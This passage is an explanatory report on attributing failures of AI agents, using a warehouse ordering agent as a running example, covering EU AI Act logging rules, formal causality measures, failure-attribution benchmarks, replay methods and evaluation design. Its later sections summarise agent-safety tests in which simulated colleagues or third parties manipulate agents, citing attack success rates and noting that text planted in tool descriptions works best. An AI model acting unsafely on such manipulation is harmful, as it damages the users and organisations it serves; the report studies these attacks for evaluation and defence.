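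A delivery robot records the corridor with its own camera, but the warehouse agent gets its information about the shelf mainly from what the clerk types. A recorder copied unchanged from a robot would store 400 as if it were a sensor reading, without the name of the person who supplied it. Much of a flight recorder's value also comes from the independent investigators who read it, but in a company the reader may be the manager who wrote the agent's instructions.

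### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require logging for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, but as of December 2026 that duty does not yet apply. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include some uses in employment. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I.

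From those dates, high-risk systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires them to be able to record events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the user's monitoring in operation. It specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These include the times of each use, the input data that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. For other systems, the article doesn't expressly require a record of who supplied an input.

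The European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. They must keep the automatic logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers. Six months may be too short for some disputes about interference, because an agent could still be relying on a false item in its memory after the company has deleted the log that shows where it came from. Deployers that control the input data must also ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative, and employers must inform affected workers before using such a system.

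The warehouse's ordering agent probably wouldn't be high-risk. The European Commission's *Employment* gives the example of a courier company's system that tracks parcels and alerts only the employee in charge when one goes astray. The Commission considers this out of scope because any monitoring of workers is incidental. A system that ranks workers by punctuality and ratings to allocate shifts is in scope. By the same reasoning, a detector that scored clerks on how suspicious their entries looked would probably be high-risk. The company would then have a legal duty to keep the detector's logs, but not those of the ordering agent that uses the clerk's counts.

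Companies also lack a finished standard to follow. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard for AI systems, on quality management. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. In May, the draft for logging, CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), reached the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment on it. According to VDE, a German technical association, the draft covers how to choose which events to log and distinguishes changes inside a system, such as in its data, from changes outside it, such as in its users.

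Many existing systems will be exempt from the duty. Under the amended Act, the rules apply to a high-risk system already on the market or in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer that installs a staff-scoring system in 2026 and never significantly changes its design may therefore never have to keep these logs under the Act.

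## Working out which action caused a failure

Suppose the warehouse's records are complete. Someone using the clerk's login entered 400 bearings when the shelf held 40, the agent never compared that count with the scanner log, and no order for bearings went out. Two people who accept these facts can still disagree about what caused the shortage, because "cause" has several precise definitions.

### Two errors that were both necessary

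*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes the but-for test, the standard legal test for causation. Under this test, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Both errors in the warehouse pass, because correcting either would have prevented the shortage.

An equation makes this explicit. Let C be 1 if the count is false, K be 1 if the agent skips its check, and S be 1 if the bearings run out. Then

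S = C × K

In the actual case, C, K and S are all 1, and changing either C or K to 0 makes S 0 too. Researchers call this a structural equation. The equation also gives S for situations that never occurred, such as one in which the agent catches a false count.

A manager who has to divide the cost of the stoppage between two budgets can use the Shapley value, a method from game theory, to give each error a share. The manager imagines the errors happening one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the difference each one makes. The stoppage required both the false count and the skipped check, so whichever comes second makes all the difference. Each comes second in one of the two orders, so each gets half the cost.

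Shah (2026) explains in *Causal Agent Replay* that testing two errors one at a time doesn't produce such shares. If the other error stays in place during each test, each error looks fully responsible, and the two effects add up to about 2. If the other error is usually absent, neither seems to matter, and the effects add up to about 0.

### When either error would have been enough

Now suppose the warehouse keeps bearings on a shelf and in an overflow bin, and a different clerk counts each. The agent adds the two counts and orders more if the total is below 100. The true counts are 40 and 10, but the clerks enter 400 and 200. The scanners are out of order that week, so the agent cannot check the counts.

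Correcting the shelf count alone would give a total of 240, and correcting the bin count alone would give 410. The agent would order nothing in either case, so neither false count passes the but-for test, even though the bearings ran out because of false counts.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl addressed cases like this in 2001 with a definition of "actual cause", which they set out in *Causes and Explanations*. It concerns particular events, such as this week's shortage, and not general tendencies, such as smoking causing cancer. The definition has three conditions:

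- The action and the failure both happened.
- The failure depends on the action in the but-for sense, either in the actual situation or in some permitted variation of it.
- The cause contains nothing superfluous. Without this condition, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing could count as the cause of a fire.

In the bearings case, one permitted variation is that the second clerk entered the true count of 10. The first clerk's entry then determines whether the agent places an order. The same is true with the clerks reversed, so each false count is an actual cause.

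The hard part is deciding which variations to permit. Halpern and Pearl revised their rules in 2005, and Halpern's 2015 paper tightened them again. In the 2015 version, an investigator may hold other facts at their actual values but may not change them. The second condition becomes

[X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

This means that the failure φ would not have happened if X had taken some other value x′ while the facts in W kept their actual values w. The two false counts meet this condition only together, because changing one leaves the other false. The 2015 version therefore treats the pair as the cause and each count as part of it.

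Holding facts fixed also helps when someone has a backup plan. Suppose a supervisor intends to change any true count of bearings to 400 before the agent reads the table, but the clerk types 400 first, so the supervisor does nothing. The clerk's entry fails the but-for test, since the supervisor would otherwise have produced the same shortage. But the supervisor made no edit, and if we hold that fact fixed, a true count from the clerk would have led to an order. The clerk's entry is therefore a cause of the shortage, while the supervisor's unused plan is not.

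Lawyers have a similar solution, the NESS test, which *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares with the structural definition. Under this test, an act is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Each false count was enough to stop the order without the other, so both are causes.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn actual cause into a number. The degree of responsibility of a cause is

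1 / (k + 1)

where k is the fewest other changes needed before the action becomes decisive. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every vote for the winner is already decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters has responsibility 1. If the result is 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote mattered, and each voter's responsibility is 1/6. An action that isn't a cause has responsibility 0.

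The table compares the two warehouse cases.

| Case | But-for causes | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| False count and skipped check, both necessary | Both | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Two false counts, either one enough | Neither | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |

The Shapley shares are the same in both cases because they always divide the whole effect. Degrees of responsibility needn't add up to 1, because they measure how close each action came to determining the outcome by itself.

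### Why none of these numbers measures guilt

Suppose the scanners are working again, both clerks enter false counts, and the agent skips a check that would have caught either error. The skipped check has a degree of responsibility of 1, and each false count has 1/2. The Shapley shares are two-thirds for the skipped check and one-sixth for each false count. The figures are the same whether the clerks made two unrelated slips or planned the shortage together. A saboteur could cut their own degree of responsibility from 1 to 1/2 by recruiting an accomplice.

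Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which takes account of what someone knew. It is the average of the person's degree of responsibility over the situations they thought possible, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

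If another supplier could have delivered the seals on time, the agent's order to the closed factory has responsibility 1 for the delay. But the agent's degree of blame is close to 0, because nothing it could read suggested that the factory was closed. Chockler and Halpern note that legal arguments may depend on what someone should have known. By that standard, the agent's ignorance about the bearings is no excuse, because it had instructions to open the scanner log.

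Even this degree of blame doesn't account for intentions, which Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out. A clerk who knows that an entry of 400 will stop the assembly line gets the same degree of blame whether they want that result or don't care. Other writers use "blame" differently. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) notes that the psychologist Bernard Weiner used it to mean roughly blameworthiness together with intention.

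The numbers also depend on which facts the investigator includes. Managers could have used software to block every order until the agent ran its comparison. If the investigator adds their failure to do so as a third necessary condition, the clerk's Shapley share of the original shortage falls from a half to a third, although the clerk's conduct hasn't changed. If the investigator leaves it out, the managers' share is zero.

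### Benchmarks for finding the decisive step

Automated failure attribution uses software, usually a language model, to find the agent and step responsible for a failure. Most researchers look for the decisive step. This amounts to asking which steps the failure would not have happened without (a but-for test) and favouring the earliest. In the warehouse example, that step is the false count.

Researchers score these methods by agent accuracy, which is how often a method identifies the right agent, and step accuracy, which is how often it identifies the exact step. Agent accuracy is usually higher because a team has few agents and each may take many steps.

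The first widely used benchmark, Who&When, appeared in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents: 126 short runs averaging about nine steps and 58 longer ones averaging about 29. Several people labelled each failure and settled their disagreements by discussion. The best accuracy initially reported at identifying the step that caused the failure was 25.5% on the short runs and 8.8% on the long ones. *RAFFLES* (2025) later reached 51.59% and 27.59% by having models repeatedly criticise a proposed answer.

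Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels. In *DoVer*, a study of debugging by intervention, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 Who&When cases and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. Agents had often tried several plans in one run, each with its own mistake, and in seven cases the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5's answers matched 53% of the labels the reviewers considered certain but only 7% of the uncertain ones.

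*Who&When Pro* (2026) creates failures with a known cause, so people don't have to guess it. It takes runs that succeeded, replays each one exactly up to a chosen step, and inserts an error there. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the benchmark, *Who&When Pro* keeps a run only if the error changes the outcome from success to failure. The benchmark contains 12,326 labelled failures from 26 source benchmarks, covering text, images and video.

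The table gives some of the best results from late 2026. *DeFA* links each step to the earlier steps it relied on and traces suspected errors through those links. The other two rows come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, in which models received only a prompt.

| Method and test | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *DeFA* with GLM-5.2, all of Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
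| *DeFA* with GLM-5.2, 300 text runs from Who&When Pro | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, short Who&When runs | 65.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, long Who&When runs | 82.1% | 35.7% |

Claude Opus 5 named the right agent but the wrong step in nearly half of the long runs. Naming the right agent may be enough to decide which one to repair, but not to tell whether the mistake came before or after a person's edit.

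Naming a step close to the one that caused the failure can still save an investigator time. When GLM-5.2 simply read a whole Who&When run, it named the exact step 17.9% of the time but came within three steps 68.5% of the time. *DeFA* raised the within-three-steps rate only to 71.7%. But in a nine-step run, three steps either way can cover most of the run.

The high scores on *Who&When Pro* call for particular caution because inserted errors apparently have recognisable wording, which a method can learn to spot. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier on the words of individual steps. It processed one step at a time, so it couldn't check a claim against anything earlier. It still found the inserted error in all 311 runs from one agent system and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs from another. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 were given the complete runs from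 the first system and scored only 56% to 59%.

On a different benchmark that mixes inserted errors with ones that agents made themselves, a similar classifier found 65.7% of the inserted errors but only 20.0% of the agents' own. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the agents' own. A method that relies on telltale wording would probably miss a false stock count, because the count is just a number.

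Many failures may have no clear decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, used replay to look for the earliest action that put an agent's goal out of reach. They found one in only 66 of 596 failed customer-service tasks (11.1%). In the others, the agent stopped while it could still have finished, and the step labelled decisive was the point where it gave up. On three sets of such tasks, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time.

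The share of failures with a verifiable step ranged from 0% to 87.4%, depending on the agent and the task. The missing order for bearings resembles the failures without a verifiable step, because the agent could still have ordered the bearings the next morning if enough stock remained.

### Reading a trace and intervening in it

A method that reads a trace can reconstruct how an error spread. In one example from *DeFA*, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, another compared two rankings at step 16, and the team gave a wrong count at step 19. The second agent had overlooked a film that was in the table, so *DeFA* correctly identified step 16 as the cause. It inferred that a correct comparison would have made the task succeed, but did not rerun the task to check.

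A reader can miss an error when its consequences are easier to notice. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues call this "downstream contamination" in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). An agent may click the wrong link once and then spend many steps failing to recover, and a method that scores each step separately may pick the last failed attempt as the cause. In the warehouse, the agent sends frantic emails to suppliers after the line stops, and a reader may notice those emails before the count of 400.

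The alternative is to change part of the failed run and run the task again. Ma and colleagues' system divides a failed run into separate attempts, proposes an error in each, and edits the instructions or the plan at that point. It keeps everything before the edit and reruns the rest three times. If at least two of the three runs succeed, it counts the explanation as validated. If the agents carry out the edit but make little or no progress, it counts the explanation as refuted.

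In one refuted case, the system's hypothesis was that a web-browsing agent had failed to find a data file about train passengers. In a rerun, the system told the agent to open the file. The agent did, but the task still failed. The agent had already opened the file in the original run. Without the rerun, a reader might have accepted the hypothesis.

Reruns often don't show which action caused a failure. On two harder sets of tasks, 58% and 67% of the tests were inconclusive, usually because an agent couldn't carry out the edit. On an easier set, 29% were inconclusive. The edits turned about 18% of failed attempts into successes on the harder sets, 28% on the easier one and 49% on a set of mathematics problems. Ma and colleagues ran the agents on GPT-4o, and newer models might follow the edits more reliably.

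A successful rerun doesn't prove the diagnosis either. An edited instruction may give the agent useful advice as well as correct the suspected error. Ma and colleagues also found that several different edits could each make the same task succeed. *CausalFlow* (2026) tries several corrections to a step and attributes the failure to that step if any of them leads to success. The more corrections it tries, the greater the chance that an unreliable agent will succeed by luck.

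Controls can reduce this problem. In *REFLECT*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) diagnose a likely error, replay the task with a specific repair, and use any change in the outcome to revise the diagnosis. They also tried placebo repairs and repairs at the wrong step. If those worked as well as the real repair, its success would be little evidence that the suspected step caused the failure. *REFLECT* located errors more accurately than other methods using the same model on all four benchmarks.

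Shah's software can sample an agent's decision again from the same model, force a particular action, replace something the agent observed, edit the earlier history, or switch to another model. After each change, it reruns the rest of the task many times and compares how often the task fails.

Rerunning an agent from an early step can make that step appear to have caused a failure when it didn't, because the agent also makes every later decision again. Suppose an agent greets a customer, decides to give an improper refund and then issues it. Rerunning from the greeting gives the agent another chance to decide against the refund, so the greeting appears to matter. Shah therefore chooses the latest step at which a fresh decision still significantly reduces the chance of failure, which in this example is the decision to give the refund.

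The rule can disagree with the usual definition of a decisive step, which selects the earliest correction that works. Shah tested the software on artificial examples with known causes. In one example, two errors were both necessary for the failure, and the software estimated their shares at 0.44 and 0.45, with almost nothing for an irrelevant third step. These tests confirm the arithmetic, but they don't show that the software works on a real company's agent.

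Redrawing the agent's decisions can also miss the cause of a failure when a person supplied false information. If the warehouse agent trusts the false count in the stock table every time, every rerun will end without an order, and none of the agent's decisions will seem to matter. To detect the false count's effect, the investigator has to replace the count the agent saw.

### A replay that corrects only the clerk's entry

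Suppose the investigator has a saved copy of the agent's state from 6:30 on the morning of the missed order, just before the agent read the stock table. The copy includes the agent's instructions, its memory, the handoff note and the scanner log. The investigator connects the agent to a dummy ordering system so the agent can't buy anything during the replay, and decides in advance to count a run as a failure if the agent neither orders bearings nor asks about them.

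The investigator first does 20 runs with nothing changed to see how often the original failure recurs, because the agent makes some choices at random. In 18 runs, the agent again does nothing about the bearings. In the other two, it opens the scanner log and queries the count.

In the next 20 runs, the investigator changes only the clerk's entry, from 400 to 40. The replacement number must come from evidence independent of the clerk, such as a physical count made that day. If the agent also reads an overnight summary that copied the 400, the investigator has to correct that too, because it contains the same false input. This time, only one of the 20 runs fails.

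A third set keeps the false count but makes the agent open the scanner log before it can finish. The table shows all the results, which are invented for illustration.

| Replay | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 18 of 20 |
| Clerk's entry corrected to 40 | 1 of 20 |
| Entry left at 400, scanner check enforced | 0 of 20 |

With samples this small, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 97% in the unchanged runs and from about 1% to 24% in the runs with the corrected entry. These ranges don't overlap, so the false count almost certainly affected the failure rate. The third set shows that the agent could have prevented the failure even with the false count. Together, these results support the earlier conclusion that both errors were necessary for the failure.

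If 17 of the 20 corrected runs had failed, the investigator would have had to look for another cause, perhaps an instruction telling the agent not to order bearings that month. The clerk's entry would still have been false, but correcting it would not have prevented the shortage.

The investigator can test the effect of withholding a fact in much the same way, by adding a sentence about the supplier's closure to the handoff note. If the agent then orders seals elsewhere, the omission affected its decision. But neither replay can show what the clerk knew or intended.

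### Whether the replay matches the original run

A replay is good evidence only if the restored agent behaves as the original would have. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argued in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (November 2026) that researchers too often skip this check. They also object to explanations based only on reading finished traces, which can show that an error and a failure occurred together but not that one caused the other.

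Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who attributes an agent's behaviour to something in its history should restore a saved state, change only that part of the history, and continue the run. The change might repair an error, insert one, replace the history with neutral text of the same length, or attribute the same words to a different source. They also propose that researchers publish a "replay certificate", which measures how closely an unedited restored run matches the live one. They say none of the replay methods they reviewed, including those by Ma, Lin and Shah, reports one.

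Their experiment shows how a replay can go wrong unnoticed. They saved 24 states in a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. A fixed program, not a language model, chose the actions. They restored five copies of each state, all with identical hashes. The five copies behaved identically to each other in all 24 states, but differently from the live run in 9 states at the 5% failure rate and in 20 states at the 20% rate.

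The saved states omitted the run's position in the sequence of computer-generated random numbers that determined the tools' failures. The live run had already used part of the sequence, but each copy started it again from the same place. The copies therefore had the same tool failures as each other but different ones from the live run, so comparing them only with each other would never have revealed the problem. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved the position, all 24 restored runs matched the live run at both rates.

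The program kept retrying failed tools until they worked, so the final grade was the same in every case. The experiment therefore doesn't show that imperfect restoration leads to wrong conclusions about what caused a failure. It is still unknown how much such differences affect agents run by language models.

Exact replay may be impossible with a model that another company hosts. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeatedly sent the same request to one such model, with the same random seed, and the text differed in all four comparisons. All 34 calls matched on a system they controlled. The hosted test was tiny, but it is a good reason for the warehouse investigator to run each version 20 times instead of once.

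Pakhomov and Nijkamp accept repeated runs for estimating how often something happens, provided that unedited restored runs match live ones closely enough. The investigator has only one live run from the morning of the shortage, but could check the method by saving the agent's state on several ordinary mornings, letting it continue, and seeing whether restored copies place similar orders. This check and the records that make a replay possible both need to be planned before a dispute. If the provider has withdrawn the model by then, the investigator can only test a substitute, which may rely on the stock table more or less than the original did.

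### Failures that begin with a person

These methods could name a person as the source of a failure, but researchers have hardly tested whether they do so correctly. *DeFA* attributes the failure to whichever agent the trace lists at the decisive step. If the trace omits the clerk's entry, the method may therefore attribute the failure to the agent that relied on the false number. Adding the entry as a step would solve that problem, but the benchmarks described here mostly cover errors by AI agents.

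The closest test of whether something other than the agent caused a failure involves badly made programming tasks. *Verifying the Verifiers* presents AutoTriage, which examines failed tasks and decides whether the agent or the task was defective. Its best version, which could run code and inspect the results, agreed closely with human judges (κ = 0.833, where 1 is perfect agreement). Weaker models too often attributed the agent's mistakes to the task. A weak model might similarly attribute an agent's errors to a clerk's inputs, but a sabotage case also involves a human suspect and requires proof of motive.

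Inserted errors don't help establish motive. *Who&When Pro* makes known changes to each run, but its labels record the kind of error, such as faulty reasoning or a wrong tool call, not the reason for it. A method could identify every decisive step correctly and still be unable to distinguish a careless coworker from a malicious one.

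## Evaluations that separate agent fault from human interference

Replaying a failed task can show what caused that failure. A manager deciding whether to keep an agent also needs to know how often it fails through its own errors and how often it fails because of what people give it. The agent's failure rate in everyday use does not separate the two.

### Why one failure rate is not enough

Suppose the warehouse agent gets 23% of its ordering tasks wrong. Let q be the share of tasks with a bad input, meaning one that is false, out of date or incomplete. If the agent fails a proportion f₀ of the tasks with good inputs and f₁ of the tasks with bad ones, then

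failure rate = (1 − q)f₀ + qf₁

A 23% failure rate can arise in many ways. The agent could fail that often with inputs that are all good. Or a quarter of the tasks could have a bad input, with the agent failing 68% of those tasks and 8% of the rest. The warehouse needs a better agent in the first case, but in the second it needs better inputs or an agent that checks them.

Some evaluators sort failures afterwards and discount those that don't seem to be the agent's fault. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), which compares simulated customers with real ones, discounts failures it attributes to the user or the test environment. With human users, this raises the success rate from 61% to 75%, so it must remove nearly half of the failures.

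Sorting failures by cause depends on someone judging every failure correctly, and even a perfect judge could blame the inputs for too many. If 25 of every 100 tasks at the warehouse have a bad input, the agent fails 17 of those 25. It would have failed two of them even with good inputs, so the bad inputs add only 15 failures. An experiment can estimate that increase directly.

### A two-by-two experiment

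In the experiment, some tasks use inputs exactly as staff supplied them, and others use inputs that an independent person has checked and corrected. Either the agent or a competent person does each task. The results in the table are invented.

| Who does the task | Failures with verified inputs | Failures with inputs as received | Added by the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 8% | 23% | 15 points |
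| Competent person | 6% | 12% | 6 points |
| Difference | 2 points | 11 points | 9 points |

The received inputs raise the agent's failure rate by 15 percentage points and the person's by 6, so the agent is 9 points more susceptible to them. If the person's rate had also risen by 15 points, the warehouse would have little reason to think the agent handles bad inputs worse than its staff do.

*SusBench* (2025) tested 29 people and five AI agents on websites with planted "dark patterns", designs that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. The people avoided 67.5% of them, the best agent avoided 68.3%, and the other agents avoided between 62.4% and 66.0%. Without the human results, a reader might have concluded that AI is unusually easy to deceive.

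The extra 9 points may not all be the agent's fault, because the person may have done better by phoning a supplier, which the agent can't do. The warehouse should either give both the same access or say in its report that it didn't.

Evaluators should also decide in advance what counts as a failure. They might reasonably accept a query from the agent when the inputs are wrong, and count an unnecessary query as a failure if it delays the order.

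The comparison also depends on whether the increase in failures is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. Suppose bad inputs had raised the agent's failure rate from 8% to 16% and the person's from 4% to 8%. The agent's rate would have risen 4 percentage points more than the person's, but both rates would have doubled. Percentage points are more useful to a manager who wants to know how many extra orders will go wrong, and that manager should choose them before seeing the results.

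### How many tasks the experiment needs

The number of tasks required in each of the four cells is roughly

n = 7.84 × V / d²

where d is the effect to be detected and V is the sum of p(1 − p) over the cells being compared, p being each cell's failure rate. The 7.84 comes from two conventional choices. One is a 5% significance level, which limits the chance of finding an effect when none exists. The other is 80% power, the chance of finding an effect of size d when it does exist.

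For the agent's 15-point rise, V is 0.08 × 0.92 + 0.23 × 0.77, or about 0.25, and n is just under 90. The 9-point difference in susceptibility involves all four cells, so V rises to about 0.41. The larger V and the smaller difference together raise n to 400.

| Question | Effect | Tasks per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Do the received inputs make the agent fail more often? | 15 points | 90 |
| Do they make the person fail more often? | 6 points | 350 |
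| Do they affect the agent more than the person? | 9 points | 400 |
| Is the agent worse than the person with verified inputs? | 2 points | 2,550 |

With 90 tasks per cell, the 9-point difference would have a 95% confidence interval of about −4 to 22 points. The warehouse could conclude that bad inputs harm the agent, but not that they harm it more than they would a person. With 400 tasks per cell, the interval would narrow to about 3 to 15 points. Few warehouses could run enough tasks to distinguish an 8% failure rate from a 6% one.

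An agent can do both versions of the same task, using separate copies of the records and a dummy ordering system. Comparing the two results removes the effect of differences between tasks and can greatly reduce the number of tasks needed. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates that 78 paired tasks are enough to detect a 10-point improvement with 80% power, and 157 to detect a 5-point one. But that calculation assumes that no task gets worse, and real changes usually improve some tasks and worsen others. *OpenGameEval* (2026), which compares models on 84 tasks in a game engine, could detect a difference of 9.2 points between a typical pair of models. With human workers, a different person has to do each version, because anyone who did both would remember the first.

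Even specialists can overestimate a study's ability to detect small effects. Pakhomov and Nijkamp planned an experiment with 288 pairs of saved states and three repetitions of each version. An earlier draft put the smallest detectable effect at 4 to 5 points, but they corrected this to 8 to 10 because the first figure didn't follow from their formula.

Related tasks also provide less information than the same number of unrelated tasks. For example, one muddled delivery can spoil every count a clerk makes that morning. If each shift contributes 20 orders and the correlation between failures within a shift is 0.05, the warehouse needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many tasks, or about 780 per cell instead of 400. *OpenGameEval* found almost no correlation among tasks that shared game files, but a warehouse would have to check its own shifts.

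The warehouse also can't make up for having too few orders by running each one many times, because 100 runs of one bearings order reveal very little about how an agent handles orders for seals. Repetition does help with an agent's randomness. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a 2% improvement takes nine runs of each agent at 80% power and 15 at 95%.

### What the design can't show

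The experiment measures the effect of bad inputs whatever their cause, so the 15 points include slips, stale entries and forgotten phone calls as well as any sabotage. The effect also depends on how often the inputs are bad. If the share of affected tasks fell from a quarter to an eighth, the agent's extra failures would fall from 15 points to 7.5 without any change in the agent.

A manager who looks for a culprit by comparing an agent's failure rates with different coworkers could end up accusing the people the agent understands least well. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked people to complete retail customer-service tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o, and did not ask anyone to obstruct it. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with white speakers of Standard American English, but only 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.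 The gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

### How a trial can go wrong

Staff who know a trial is under way may enter counts more carefully, which would make the agent's inputs more accurate than usual. The warehouse should still tell staff about the monitoring, but it can tell them well in advance and then pick the trial days at random. It can also compare the error rate during the trial with the rate in earlier random audits.

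A saboteur who can choose the agent's tasks can make it look less reliable than a human coworker without falsifying anything. Suppose the agent and the coworker both fail 4% of easy orders and 20% of hard ones. If half of the agent's orders are hard but only one in eight of the coworker's are, the agent will fail 12% of its orders and the coworker 6%. Software should assign tasks at random from a fixed list and log any task that someone later withdraws or reassigns.

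Verified inputs are only as reliable as the person who checks them. If that person misses a third of the bad inputs, the agent's failure rate with "verified" inputs will be 13% instead of 8%. The apparent effect of the inputs will shrink from 15 points to 10, and the missing 5 points will look like the agent's own failures. A clerk who certified their own counts could therefore shift blame to the agent without changing anything else.

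The agent's vendor has the opposite interest. It could "correct" the inputs by adding useful facts that nobody at the warehouse would normally have, which would make the agent look better and the staff look worse. To prevent both problems, two people who have no stake in the result and don't know how the agent performed should check the inputs separately, following a written rule about what they may change. They will probably still miss some facts that nobody wrote down.

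Coworkers can also adapt their interference to the trial. A clerk who learns that someone is checking the counts may enter them correctly and start leaving facts out of handoff notes. If the trial covers only counts, the manager will see an improvement while the agent does as badly as before. Repeating the trial at irregular intervals and including every kind of input makes such a switch harder to hide.

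Planted errors of a known type are useful because they don't depend on what staff do. The warehouse could copy 300 past orders, leave 100 unchanged, put a wrong count in another 100, and delete the mention of a supplier's closure from the handoff notes of the rest. It would then know which inputs were wrong and could measure how often the agent notices each kind of error. Planted errors can also test the verifiers. The warehouse should get documented permission for these tests and run them only on copies of its records, so that no planted error reaches a real order.

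Planted errors measure how susceptible the agent is, but not how often staff interfere. They may also be easier or harder to notice than those a hostile colleague would introduce.

### Simulated colleagues with hostile aims

Researchers have built several large tests in which language models or scripts play the people around an agent. Most measure whether someone can make the agent do harm, such as leaking a file, not whether they can make it fail at its own job, so they are only indirect evidence about deliberate degradation.

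*OPENAGENTSAFETY* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) describes the test that most closely resembles an office. It has 356 tasks in a sealed environment with real tools, including a browser, a file system and a chat program. GPT-4o plays the colleagues and customers, some of whom have hostile or conflicting aims. One is a sales director who wants the agent to delete two other departments' lines from a budget and claims the file is only a preview.

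Agents behaved unsafely in 49% (Claude Sonnet 4) to 73% (o3-mini) of the runs that reached the risky point. In tasks with an honest user and a malicious colleague, the seven models' rates ranged from 44.9% to 69.2%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The malicious colleagues can't be blamed for all of this, because the agents still behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of tasks when the user was honest and no colleague was involved. Those were different tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that a malicious colleague makes an agent safer, either. To measure the colleague's effect, the researchers would have to run each task with both a hostile colleague and an honest one.

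The percentages exclude runs that failed before the agent reached the risky request, which made up between 35% and 49% of runs. Including them would lower Claude Sonnet 4's figure from 49% to about 30%, but it would also count an agent that never opened the budget as having resisted the sales director. The automated judge, GPT-4.1, was also unreliable. In a sample of 100 runs by GPT-4o, human reviewers rated 71.7% unsafe, while GPT-4.1 rated only 35.9% unsafe. GPT-4.1 often misclassified minor technical errors as early failures.

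*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a larger scale, in simulated versions of more than 50 services such as Gmail, Slack and PayPal. In 1,998 tasks, a third party tried to manipulate an agent that was working for an honest user. In another 1,878, the user was the attacker. A further 2,806 tasks measured whether the agents could do their jobs when nobody interfered.

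| Agent software and model | Ordinary tasks completed | Third-party attacks that succeeded | User attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 86.3% | 17.7% | 28.9% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 80.8% | 25.2% | 26.9% |
| OpenAI Agents, GPT-OSS-120B | 36.2% | 28.5% | 46.5% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 35.6% | 38.6% |
| OpenAI Agents, GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 40.0% | 51.0% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 83.3% | 41.7% | 59.6% |
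| OpenAI Agents, GPT-5.2 | 80.5% | 46.7% | 58.8% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 87.0% | 55.7% | 47.9% |

The ordinary tasks are needed to interpret the rest. GPT-OSS-120B appears to resist third parties better than most of the others, but it completed barely a third of its ordinary tasks, so some attacks probably failed because it couldn't carry them out. The other agents failed between 13% and 22% of ordinary tasks when nobody was attacking them. GPT-5.2 gave in to third parties less often in OpenClaw than in OpenAI's software, so what looks like a fault in the model may be caused by the software around it.

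These rates don't predict how often a hostile clerk would succeed, because Chen and colleagues developed their attacks against an agent running on GPT-5.1 and kept high-quality ones that had worked. Many of the attacks also used routes that few coworkers can reach. Against Gemini 3 Pro, material planted in the agent's tool descriptions succeeded 63.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for material planted in its surroundings, such as emails. Subtracting one column of the table from another doesn't measure the effect of interference either, because a two-by-two experiment needs the same definition of failure in every cell, and completing a task and achieving an attacker's goal are different outcomes.

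### The same task alone and with a user

*REALCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a matched comparison. Agents were given 101 command-line tasks in two forms. In one, the agent received complete instructions and worked alone. In the other, a simulated user released the instructions gradually, corrected the agent, changed requirements and sometimes stated false premises. The same check of the finished work decided whether the agent passed in both forms.

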